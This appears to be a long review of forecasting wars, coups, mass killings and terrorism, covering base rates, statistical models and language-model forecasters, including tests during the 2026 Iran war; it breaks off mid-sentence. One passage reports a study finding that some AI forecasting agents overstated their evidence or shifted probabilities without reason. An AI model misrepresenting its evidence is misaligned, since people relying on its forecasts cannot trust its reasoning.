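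Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann argued in 2017 that forecasts for whole countries were unlikely to improve much. As Blattman and colleagues summarise the argument, events across such large areas and long periods are too complex and random. More years of data would not necessarily solve this. If the causes of war change, cases from the 1990s may be of little use in predicting the next outbreak, so the number of useful examples may grow more slowly than the dataset.

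The record of Conflictforecast.org is some evidence that the causes of outbreaks do not change rapidly. Mueller and colleagues found that its AUC for onsets after five years of peace showed little trend between 2010 and 2020, a period that included the Arab Spring and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, although monthly retraining would have helped the model adapt. The result also gives slight reason to doubt that longer records will solve the problem, because the model had about ten more years of training data at the end of the period than at the start.

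### Whether better data and methods can help

Mueller and Rauh's results show that forecasters can easily mistake a lack of data for a limit on what anyone can predict. Using only the history of violence, they could predict outbreaks after ten years of peace little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. Adding news articles raised the AUC to 0.79. Those articles were already available, but researchers first had to find a way to use them.

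The choice of method also mattered. With both news and history as predictors, the random forest reached 0.79 for these outbreaks, while a form of logistic regression reached 0.64 and a neural network only 0.54. The logistic regression scored higher, at 0.74, with news alone. Mueller and Rauh attribute the random forest's advantage to the fact that its predictions from the same news can vary with a country's history. Articles about peace talks, for example, may mean something different in a country where a war has just ended than in one with no recent war. The differences between methods are large, but the exact scores are uncertain because there were so few onsets.

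Wannefors (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Conflict Forecasting*, used UCDP's unpublished records of low-level violence that never reached 25 deaths a year, the threshold for an armed conflict. Most datasets leave these cases out, so a model cannot compare them with cases that escalated. Wannefors trained models on data from 1990 to 2021 and tested them on onsets between January 2022 and January 2026.

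In the preliminary results, a model of risk factors improved the forecasts, probably because of the new records. Another model added factors that might stop violence from escalating, such as agreements between the parties, but did not improve the forecasts. A combination of the two models made the fewest incorrect predictions of onset, especially when Wannefors gave credit for false alarms in places where conflict broke out later. This scoring is generous, because almost any warning about a country at constant risk may eventually turn out to be right.

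These results are directly relevant to Gartzke's argument because they concern which tense situations turn into armed conflict. If they hold up, this escalation is at least partly predictable. They are less informative about a country like Belarus before August 2020, where there may be no earlier violence to record.

In The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026), Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit says that his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only when violence is already under way. He considers all of the models unreliable for new conflicts. This is one user's judgement, but it fits the large drop in precision that Mueller and colleagues found.

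Scognamillo thinks the available data often miss what triggers a crisis. For example, a change in how people perceive inequality may matter more than a rise in inequality itself. Surveys could measure some of these changes, so new conflicts may still be predictable, but a survey taken once a year could easily miss a sudden shift in opinion.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test Gartzke's argument by making a fixed list of every country that meets a stated definition of crisis, such as a violent dispute over an election, and publishing in advance the probability that each crisis will become an armed conflict within a year. They would then add new kinds of data, such as local surveys or phone records, and see whether the forecasts became better at separating the crises that escalated from those that did not.

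Adding data should raise the AUC within this list if the main problem is missing data, but the AUC should stay close to 0.5 if the outcome depends almost entirely on hidden information. The test would need to run for years, because even with 30 escalations among 120 crises, a model with no skill would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95 percent of tests.

The researchers would also have to count outbreaks in countries that were not on their list. In those cases they would have failed to recognise a crisis, and Gartzke's argument does not explain such failures. Wannefors's study used a similar design but tested its models on years that had already passed.

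If a system clearly succeeded in predicting which crises would escalate, that would show the outcome was not entirely hidden. Failure would be harder to interpret, because some untested source of data might still have worked. Gartzke's explanation would become more convincing if several systems using very different data all detected the crises but none could predict which ones would escalate.

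## Wars between states, coups, mass killing and terrorist attacks

Most of the forecasts described so far concern violence within countries. Wars between states, mass killings and coups are rarer than civil conflicts. Terrorist attacks are common worldwide, but individual attacks are hard to predict. Forecasters therefore rely heavily on base rates, which can differ a thousandfold depending on the cases chosen for comparison.

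### Base rates for wars between states

*Catching the trigger* (Herlé 2023) covers every pair of 187 states in each month from 1995 to 2014. A militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, began in 833 of the 4,173,840 pair-months, or about one in 5,000. In a separate tally of 1,142 dispute records from the same years, 46 (4 percent) reached the level of war. That is about one war for every 7,500 pair-years, counting each pair of states once per year.

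Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, calls the rate of war across all pairs of countries "almost useless", because most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have nothing to fight about. Analysts usually want to know what will happen once troops are moving or a leader has issued an ultimatum, so Rao recommends comparing a crisis with earlier crises.

Rao takes these rates from the International Crisis Behavior project, which has records going back to the end of the First World War. The project counts a situation as a crisis if leaders see a serious threat, have limited time to respond and face a real possibility of military hostilities. Since 1945, 17 percent of these crises have become full-scale wars. Roughly one in four passed without violence, one in three went no further than minor clashes, and one in four led to serious fighting short of war. The way a crisis began made a large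 difference:

| Comparison group | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of countries, 1995–2014 | War | about 0.013% a year |
| Militarised disputes, 1995–2014 | War | 4% |
| Crises since 1945 | Full-scale war | 17% |
| Crises that began with violence | Serious clashes or full-scale war | 61% |
| Crises that began with a non-violent military move | Serious clashes or full-scale war | 19% |
| Crises that began with a verbal, political or economic act | Serious clashes or full-scale war | 23% |

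Crises in which leaders saw a threat to their country's existence led to serious clashes or war 69 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for less grave crises.

These rates are much better starting points than the rate for all pairs, but they apply only after a crisis has begun. To estimate next year's risk, a forecaster also needs the probability of a crisis. If two neighbours have a 5 percent chance of entering a crisis next year, and 17 percent of crises become wars, their risk of war from a new crisis is about 0.9 percent.

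The rates also have no deadline, so a crisis that becomes a war after eight months counts as an escalation, even though it would not count for a question about the next 30 days. When a crisis begins with violence, the opening attack may itself be a serious clash, so part of the 61 percent may describe fighting that has already happened.

### Models of wars between states

Herlé found that the recent successes of conflict forecasting had not extended to wars between states, and tried to improve on earlier models by adding data from news reports. The models used 11 slow-changing facts about each pair of states, such as whether they shared a border, had an alliance or possessed nuclear weapons. They also used 268 monthly counts of different kinds of events that software extracted from the reports. Herlé tested random forests and gradient boosting, the two tree-based methods described earlier.

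The news counts did not improve the forecasts. The models were fairly good at recognising whether a dispute was under way, but Herlé judged their forecasts of new disputes too weak for any early-warning system, even though the test made the task look easier than it is. Half the cases in Herlé's balanced data were conflicts, whereas in the full data only about one pair-month in 850 had a dispute under way.

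Because new disputes are so rare, even a much better model would raise far more false alarms than correct ones. A model that caught 80 percent of the 833 disputes and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the other pair-months would raise about 41,700 false alarms, or 63 for each of the 666 disputes it caught. Herlé cites a yearly model by Williford and Atkinson that identified about 80 percent of new conflicts but also predicted many that never happened.

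The set of countries can also change. Herlé points out that a model trained when the Soviet Union was a single country could not have predicted a war between Russia and Ukraine.

### Ukraine in 2022

Two of the main public systems gave no probability for Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. ViEWS had published forecasts only for Africa, and presented its new worldwide model in a report dated 31 May 2022. Conflictforecast.org does not forecast invasions of one country by another.

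A later test of either system on data up to January 2022 could be informative, but it would not be a prospective forecast. The result would also depend on how the event was defined. Fighting had continued in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so a model that gave a high probability of some deaths there in 2022 would have been right without predicting the invasion.

An essay in La Vie des idées, a French online magazine, concluded that quantitative tools had contributed little to forecasting the war, despite a decade of investment by governments and international organisations. Germany's foreign ministry, for example, had built an early-warning tool called PREVIEW.

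In *Lessons from forecasting the Ukraine*, Hanania describes posting dated estimates of the chance of an invasion of Ukraine by the end of 2022 and comparing them with the median forecast on Metaculus. These forecasts show that people were able to make forecasts at the time, but not how accurate a statistical model would have been.

### Iran in 2026

An archived model forecast covers Iran, but it does not give a probability of war. Iran was not on the VIEWS list, published by PRIO, of the ten countries with the highest expected death tolls for 2026. Burkina Faso was tenth with 1,200 expected deaths, so the forecast for Iran must have been about 1,200 or fewer for the whole year.

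On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to ACLED's *Middle East Special Issue* (2026), this started a full-scale war that quickly spread across the region. ACLED's *Raleigh Report April 2026* (2026) counts 1,347 deaths in Iran in the first 32 days. In little more than a month, Iran probably passed the death toll that VIEWS had forecast for the whole year. The comparison is rough because VIEWS forecasts deaths as counted by UCDP, whose methods differ from ACLED's.

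This was a poor forecast of the number of deaths, but it does not show that VIEWS gave war a very low probability. A 5 percent chance of a war that killed 10,000 people would add only 500 to the expected toll, which would not be enough to put Iran on the list. Judging the forecast properly would require the probabilities VIEWS gave to different death tolls, preferably from its last monthly update before the attack.

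Other forecasters saw the danger more clearly, though they also had more recent information. Mammoth Times' *The Price of Conflict* (2026) reports that on 14 January traders on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the probability of a US strike on Iran by June at 83 percent. A strike was also easier to predict than a war, since a single limited attack would have been enough. On 27 February, the day before the attack, ACLED's *Q&A* (2026) described Iran as on "the edge of war", but this was its analysts' judgement, not a CAST forecast. OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran* (2026) records that journalists had also asked chatbots for the date of an attack.

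A forecaster who used Rao's crisis rates would still have had to choose among three rates of escalation to serious clashes or war. The rate was 19 percent if the crisis began with the American military build-up, 61 percent if it continued the twelve-day war of June 2025 and so had begun with violence, and 69 percent if Iran's leaders thought the survival of their state was at stake. A forecaster could defend any of these as a starting point, so readers of the forecast would need to know which one the forecaster chose.

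The war also exposed a weakness of forecasting each country separately. Iran attacked all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council for the first time, including Qatar and Oman, which had close diplomatic ties with Iran. According to ACLED, few of the Gulf monarchies had anticipated this. A model that relied on the recent history of violence in Bahrain or Kuwait would probably not have predicted it either, because the danger came from a dispute between other countries.

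### How large a war can become

Wars between states are rare, and their death tolls vary widely. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examined the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War project recorded from 1823 to 2003. A new one began every 1.91 years on average. Each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16,634,907.

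Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed, because extremely large events are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Clauset fitted one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, a power law, to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. According to this fit, the share of these wars that kill at least x people is:

share = (x ÷ 7,061)^(−0.53)

For 1,000 such wars, the formula gives these numbers:

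| Battle deaths | Wars at least this large |
|---|---|
| 7,061 | 1,000 |
| 70,610 | 295 |
| 706,100 | 87 |
| 7,061,000 | 26 |

For each tenfold increase in death toll, the number of wars falls by only about 70 percent. Human heights vary far less, and nobody is even twice as tall as the average adult. In Clauset's example, if heights in the United States followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

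When a few wars are far deadlier than the rest, an average based on past cases can be badly misleading. If ten wars kill 10,000 people each, their average toll is 10,000. If the next war is as deadly as the Second World War, the average rises to about 1.5 million. Someone who had seen only the first ten wars could not have predicted the toll of the eleventh from their average.

The formula also implies that about 1.6 percent of wars with at least 7,061 deaths would be as large as the Second World War. Wars above that threshold began about once every 3.5 years, so one as large as the Second World War would occur about every 220 years, with roughly a 37 percent chance of at least one in a century. Clauset estimates 43 percent, after fitting the model to many random resamples of the data. Both figures assume that the risk has not changed since 1823.

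### What a long peace can prove

No war since 1945 has been as deadly as the Second World War, and the major powers have mostly avoided fighting one another directly. Historians call this period the Long Peace. How much weight forecasters should give to wars before 1945 depends on whether the Long Peace reflects a lasting fall in the risk of war or simply good luck.

Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which is the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars studied. From 1823 to 1939 there were 19 large wars, about one every six years, but from 1940 to 2003 there were only five, about one every 13 years. To test whether luck could explain this drop, Clauset ran simulations that kept the starting date of every war but gave each one a death toll drawn at random from the historical list. In 62 percent of the simulations, there was a period at least as long and as peaceful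 as the one after 1939, even though the underlying risk never changed.

Clauset continued the simulations into the future and estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about 100 more years before it was statistically distinguishable from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, the time needed would be only a few decades shorter.

The 62 percent figure makes the Long Peace look less remarkable than a simpler test does. Clauset counted a simulation if it had a peaceful period anywhere in the 181 years. The simpler test covers only 1940–2003 and assumes that large wars continued at their earlier rate. About ten would then be expected, with a roughly 5 percent chance of five or fewer. That result favours a real decline, but it overstates the evidence because people chose the dividing line after seeing how peaceful the later period was. Clauset concludes that a change is possible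 but cannot have been dramatic.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Their data include civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average, but the gaps typically differed from this average by 114 years.

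If such conflicts occur at random, on average once every 93 years, there is about a 52 percent chance of 60 years without one. Cirillo and Taleb therefore write that the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change in violence. When they adjusted past death tolls for world population growth, the average gap fell to 35 years. At that rate, the chance of 60 years without one would be about 18 percent, so such a gap would still not be unusual.

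They also argue that the average toll in the records understates how deadly wars are likely to be, because the largest possible wars have not happened. Their method fits a heavy-tailed distribution but caps a war's deaths at the world's population. Depending on which conflicts they included, the expected toll in the population-adjusted data was about 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average. When they randomly removed up to 10 percent of the larger conflicts, repeating this 100,000 times, the tail stayed very heavy in more than 99 percent of cases. This suggests that missing records would not change the result much, but the estimate still relies on extrapolating far beyond any war in the data.

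### The case for a real decline

Other researchers think that war has become less frequent or less deadly. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled wars between states of every size, unlike studies that look only at the largest wars. They found that 1950 was the most likely year for a change in the distribution of battle deaths. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the periods before and after it still differed clearly.

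In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object to the data Clauset used. For much of the period, the Correlates of War list of wars between states includes only countries that Britain or France recognised, so it leaves out many colonial wars and shows China at peace until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. These omissions make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was and hide a later decline in war.

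Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars instead, a dataset of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. It includes civil wars in which organised armies fought each other, and its threshold is 500 battlefield deaths. If wars had continued after 1950 at their earlier rate, the numbers would have compared as follows:

| Battlefield deaths | Wars expected, 1951–2011 | Wars that occurred |
|---|---|---|
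| At least 500 | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 | 4 | 4 |

If the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing 49 or fewer wars would be less than one in 10,000. For wars with more than 4,178 deaths, the median in the dataset, the chance of a result this low is about 3 percent. The last row is calculated from the ten wars with more than 100,000 deaths that the dataset lists from 1800 to 1950. It shows no decline, but there are too few cases to conclude that the rate is stable. Spagat and colleagues point out that a 30 percent slowdown would probably go undetected even among wars above the median.

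The evidence for a decline is stronger when deaths are measured as a share of the world's population. *After the Hemoclysm* likens this to using murder rates instead of murder counts. Clauset replies that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline, and that a larger population in Canada would not make a war in Yemen deadlier. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) found some evidence of a decline from 1947, but not when it used untransformed death tolls.

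Deaths per head are better for estimating how likely a person is to die in battle, while total deaths are better for estimating the chance of a war that kills ten million people. Both measures can understate the violence of recent wars compared with earlier ones, because better military medicine now saves soldiers whose wounds would once have killed them.

The review *Is war in decline* (2025) concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945 but that war in general may not have. The Project Mars data justify forecasting a lower rate of conventional wars overall, but they include too few of the very largest wars to justify a similar reduction for those.

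### Mass killing

The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing. It defines a mass killing as one in which an armed group deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians within a year or less, targeting them as members of a particular group. A new mass killing begins in only one or two countries in a typical year, so the annual base rate is about 1 percent per country.

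The project's forecasts cover two years. Its model is a logistic regression with more than 30 predictors, including population, infant mortality, political freedoms, armed conflict and past mass killings. With so many predictors and so few events, an ordinary regression could easily pick up accidental patterns. To reduce this risk, the project uses elastic-net regularisation, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors and reduces some to zero.

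In the project's tests on past years, about two-thirds of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30. A random list of 30 of the roughly 165 ranked countries would have included about 18 percent of them. The model did much better than chance in these tests, but they were not forecasts made in advance.

Most of the countries on the list will still not have a new mass killing. If three mass killings begin over two years and two of them are in the top 30 countries, the other 28 countries are false alarms, and the precision is about 7 percent. This can be acceptable if being listed leads to closer monitoring, which costs little. The list would be a weak basis for evacuating people or sending troops.

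Many of the predictors change slowly, so the ranking is better suited to showing where the risk is high than when killing will begin. It also covers only killings within a country, so a massacre by an invading army would not count.

### Coups

The data on coups go back further and are more consistent than the data on mass killings. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded, or about 7.5 attempts and 3.7 successful coups a year. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and count it as successful if the new rulers hold power for at least seven days.

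Between 2020 and 2025, soldiers took power in Mali twice, in Burkina Faso twice, and in Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. That is 11 coups, or nearly two a year, about half the average for 1950–2010. The base rate for 2020–2025 was therefore roughly 1 percent per country per year. The count leaves out Chad, where the army installed the president's son after the president died in 2021.

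As with wars, the base rate depends heavily on the comparison group. Ten of the 11 coups were in Africa, where the rate was about 3 percent per country per year, compared with about 0.1 percent in the rest of the world. Past coups also help predict new ones, since the second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso each came within ten months of the first. A rule that gave a warning after every successful coup would have predicted both second coups but missed the coup in Gabon, where one family had held power since 1967.

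The best-known public system for forecasting coups was CoupCast, created by the One Earth Future foundation and later moved to the University of Central Florida. It estimated each country's risk of a coup attempt in the coming month from data on the type of government, the leader's time in office, elections, past coups and economic conditions. Its public updates stopped in the early 2020s, so it did not build a long record of prospective forecasts.

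The main conflict systems do not fill this gap. VIEWS forecasts deaths and CAST forecasts violent events, so both could miss a bloodless coup. A successor to CoupCast that published monthly forecasts would need about ten years, at the recent rate of coups, to cover 20 successful ones. Including failed attempts would give researchers more cases to test, but it would change the question, because the conditions that lead officers to attempt a coup may differ from those that let it succeed.

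### Terrorist attacks and assassinations

The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland lists more than 200,000 terrorist attacks worldwide between 1970 and 2020, an average of about 4,000 a year, so a forecast that one will happen somewhere next month is almost certain to be right. It is harder to forecast how many attacks a region will have, and harder still to forecast a particular attack.

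Regional forecasts of terrorism can be useful where attacks are frequent. In *Predicting non-state terrorism worldwide* (2021), André Python and colleagues tested models that used public data to forecast attacks locally, one week ahead. In regions where terrorism was relatively common, the models were accurate, and those that also used information such as local geography and political conditions did better than those based only on past attacks. Among the public systems, ACLED's CAST comes closest to this kind of forecast, but it does not separate terrorism from other violence.

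A good regional forecast can give very little information about a single attack. Suppose a province has an average of three attacks every four weeks, spread evenly over 20 districts. If the attacks occur independently, the chance of at least one in the next four weeks is 95 percent, but the chance of one in a particular district on a particular day is only about 0.5 percent. To forecast a particular attack, police would need information about the people planning it, which public event data do not contain.

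The death tolls of terrorist attacks are heavy-tailed, like those of wars, so the largest attacks are less improbable than they may seem. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), Clauset and Ryan Woodard estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance that at least one attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 would occur between 1968 and 2007. The estimate covers the whole world over four decades, so it would not have helped anyone identify the target or the date.

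Assassinations of national leaders are much rarer than terrorist attacks. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), found that assassins had killed a national leader in nearly two out of every three years since 1950. With 150 to 190 countries, that is a risk of about 0.4 percent per leader per year. Of the 251 serious attempts in their data from 1875 to 2004, 59 killed the leader. Small differences, such as the path of a bullet, could decide the outcome, so a model might identify leaders who are more likely to be attacked but could hardly predict which of them would survive.

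The 0.4 percent rate would also have been a poor guide to the danger facing Khamenei in February 2026. Most past assassins were individuals or small groups, but Khamenei died in the opening strikes of a war. His risk depended mainly on whether the United States and Israel would attack and whether they would target Iran's leaders, so past crises between states would have been a better starting point than past assassinations.

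## Language models as conflict forecasters

A statistical system can forecast only the kinds of event recorded in its training data. A large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can give a probability for any event described in ordinary language, including a coup, an assassination or the fall of a government. This is useful for rare events that no statistical system covers, but it is hard to check whether the probabilities are accurate.

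### From a question to a probability

A language model can answer a forecasting question immediately, using only what it learned in training. Most serious systems add several steps. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, along with other research, and describes the methods that successful systems tend to share:

1. The system receives a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, such as whether ACLED will record more than 50 battles in Mali next month.
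2. The model searches the web for recent news and for the base rate of similar events. It can search again in light of what it finds.
3. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability.
4. The software repeats the process several times, often with different models, and averages the answers. Three runs might give 4, 6 and 11 percent, for an average of 7 percent.
5. A formula corrects the average for errors that the system tended to make on earlier questions.

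The correction in the last step is called recalibration. A common version, Platt scaling, works with odds:

ln(corrected odds) = a + b × ln(original odds)

Developers estimate a and b from settled questions. If a system's forecasts have been too cautious, b will be greater than 1. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, for example, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 78 percent, and a forecast of 5 percent becomes 1.2 percent. In Metaculus's tests, recalibration lowered the Brier score of yes-or-no forecasts by an average of 0.016. But if few of the settled questions concerned rare events, developers have little reason to trust the change from 5 percent to 1.2 percent.

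Some developers also set a minimum and a maximum probability, so that one misread article cannot produce a very bad score. In a survey after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting bots, 38 percent of the winners reported doing this. A minimum of 2 percent makes sense for most tournament questions, but it would overstate the risk tenfold for a country that has been at peace for ten years, where the chance of an outbreak in a given month is about 0.2 percent.

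Written reasoning makes a forecast easier to check, but a correct forecast does not show that the reasoning was sound. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents to answer 30 live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They found that some agents overstated their evidence or changed a probability without good reason. Agents predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with these errors as in attempts without them.

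### Why tests on past events fail

Statistical models can suffer from data leakage, and language models are especially prone to it because they train on so much text. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on text from 2024 to forecast whether Russia will invade Ukraine in February 2022. A high probability would not be evidence of forecasting skill, because the training data contain thousands of accounts of the invasion. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric leakage because the outcome is already stored in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

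Telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows does not make it forecast as if it didn't know them. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores between models told to pretend they did not know the outcomes and models that did not know them.

A model whose training ended before an event can still find the outcome through a web search. Search services can filter pages by date, but an article previewing an election may keep its original date after an editor adds the result. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured this problem by saving search results while questions were still open and repeating the searches after the questions were settled. With one search service, the later results essentially revealed the answer to 92 percent of the questions, even with a date filter. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, had a Brier score of 0.224 with the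 earlier results and 0.080 with the later ones. Lower scores are better, so the later results made the model look like a much better forecaster than it was.

This casts doubt on some claims that AI has matched the best human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that one system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The test used questions that had already been settled. Its developers found leaks in only 1.65 percent of the search results, but a single leaked article can be enough to answer a question.

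Researchers can avoid both kinds of leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet. They can also save search results before the outcome, as Tao and colleagues did, and later give them to models whose training also ended before the outcome.

### Escalation in 22 countries

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) directly compares language models with a simple statistical model of conflict. The task was to predict whether deaths recorded by ACLED in a country over the next 30 days would exceed 130 percent of their recent level. The test covered 30 periods in each of 22 countries, and deaths exceeded the threshold in 132 of the 660 cases. Most of the countries already had serious violence, so the test measured how well the models predicted escalation rather than new wars.

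The two language models were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They received only the name of the country and the dates. The statistical model was a logistic regression that did not have the country as an input. It used 11 features of the previous 30 days, including the number of deaths, the number of violent events and whether the violence was rising, stable or falling.

Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, which combines precision and recall:

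F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. It gives no credit for correctly predicting that violence will not escalate. The counts in this table follow from the rounded rates that Nemkova reports:

| Forecaster | Warnings | Correct warnings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 | 78 | 30% | 59% | 0.402 |
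| Llama-3.3-70B | 456 | 110 | 24% | 83% | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 273 | 68 | 25% | 52% | 0.333 |
| A warning every time | 660 | 132 | 20% | 100% | 0.333 |

The regression was the best of the four, but about 70 percent of its warnings were false alarms. GPT-4o did no better on F1 than a rule that always predicts escalation.

Nemkova also divided the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event, which was 0.29 for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, and it occurred in 53. In the four with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), escalation occurred in five cases, and GPT-4o never predicted it. The regression predicted all five, with 17 false alarms.

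Llama gave the same forecast in all 30 periods for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. Nemkova concludes that language models sort countries into categories rather than forecast conflict.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. A person given only the country and the dates would also have little reason to change the answer from month to month. GPT-4o's answers also partly reflected real differences in risk. Violence escalated in 25 percent of the cases in the least-covered countries and 4 percent in the most-covered ones, so GPT-4o was right in 115 of the 120 cases in the most-covered countries. Those countries had only five escalations, which are too few to show how well any system predicts them.

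In a second test, Nemkova gave the language models three monthly totals of violent events. Their forecasts got worse, with F1 falling to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. This is better evidence that the models were bad at interpreting conflict data. But they had older and less relevant information than the regression, because the totals ended before the 30-day period that the regression used and counted events, although the question was about deaths.

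Both models date from 2024, and neither could search the web. The study shows that asking an older chatbot about a country by name is a poor way to forecast escalation. It does not test the systems with search, repeated runs and recalibration that people now use.

### Forecasts during the Iran war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave newer models much more information. They chose 11 moments between 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and 6 March. At each moment, five models received news articles published up to that point and answered three to five questions, 42 in all. The war began after the models' training had ended, so they could not have learned the outcomes from their training data.

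The researchers scored each forecast as 1 minus the distance between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50 percent would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, but it varied by subject:

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Energy and shipping | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war and first retaliation | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and nuclear escalation | 0.67 |
| Iran's leadership and diplomacy | 0.67 |

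The models did best, at 0.85, on the effects of Qatar's decision to halt gas production. A loss of supply has fairly predictable consequences, such as higher prices and a search for other suppliers. They did worst, at 0.55, on questions from 3 March about whether more countries would join the war, whether several would begin ground operations and whether Iran would increase its support for Hezbollah. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.35 on these, worse than it would have done by answering 50 percent each time.

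The models' written answers help explain some of the differences. Before the war, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in US-Iran talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more to the size of the American military build-up. Gemini also rated British involvement much more likely than Claude or GPT-5.4 did, apparently because opposition politicians were calling for it. Before the first strikes, all the models predicted that the crisis would end fairly quickly. By 6 March, they mostly predicted at least several more weeks of heavy fighting.

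The scores are hard to interpret because the scoring rule rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected score of 0.58, while a forecast of 100 percent has an expected score of 0.70. Li and colleagues warn that some models may have benefited from this, and they treat the scores as secondary to the written answers.

Hindsight may also have made the questions easier. The researchers waited until after the events to choose which moments to ask about, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which ones they remembered best. One question for 28 February was whether Gulf states could become targets of Iranian retaliation, which someone who knows they became targets is more likely to ask. A forecaster who always predicted escalation might have scored well, but the study does not include such a baseline.

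Even if the models had scored better, the study would be little evidence that they can predict a war during peacetime. American forces were in place by 27 February, and the news was full of warnings. The models had to forecast how a visible crisis would develop, which is easier than predicting violence in a country where almost nobody expects it.

### Superforecasters and prediction markets

The main comparison between AI and expert human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It regularly publishes new questions about future events. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the other half from five data sources, including ACLED.

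AI systems have improved quickly on ForecastBench. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with repeated web searches. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the questions generated from data.

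The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to use statistical adjustments to compare people and AI systems that answered different questions. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services.

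Metaculus has professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers January to May 2026, a team of ten professionals again beat the best bots. The team answered 99 questions, and the typical examples are about company results and share offerings, not war.

Markets are harder to beat than most individual forecasters are. ForecastBench shows its participants a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did reliably worse than they would have by submitting that price. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Without the price, the benchmark's own simple AI forecasters did little better than answering 50 percent to every question.

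ForecastGym tested models without access to the market price. On 144 questions from September 2026, mostly outside politics, four models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, while the market scored 0.176. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had been settled, scored 0.208. When a model did much worse than the market, it was usually because its search had missed public information. This could be a serious weakness when forecasting conflict in countries with few journalists. Switching search services changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models.

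### The conflict questions in ForecastBench

The July results combine ACLED questions with questions about share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia, and do not include a separate score for the ACLED questions. A system could therefore match superforecasters overall without being good at predicting violence.

The 40 ACLED questions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* show how easy it can be to get a good score. Only five resolved yes, all of them among the 20 about a rise of any size, so simple forecasts would have done well:

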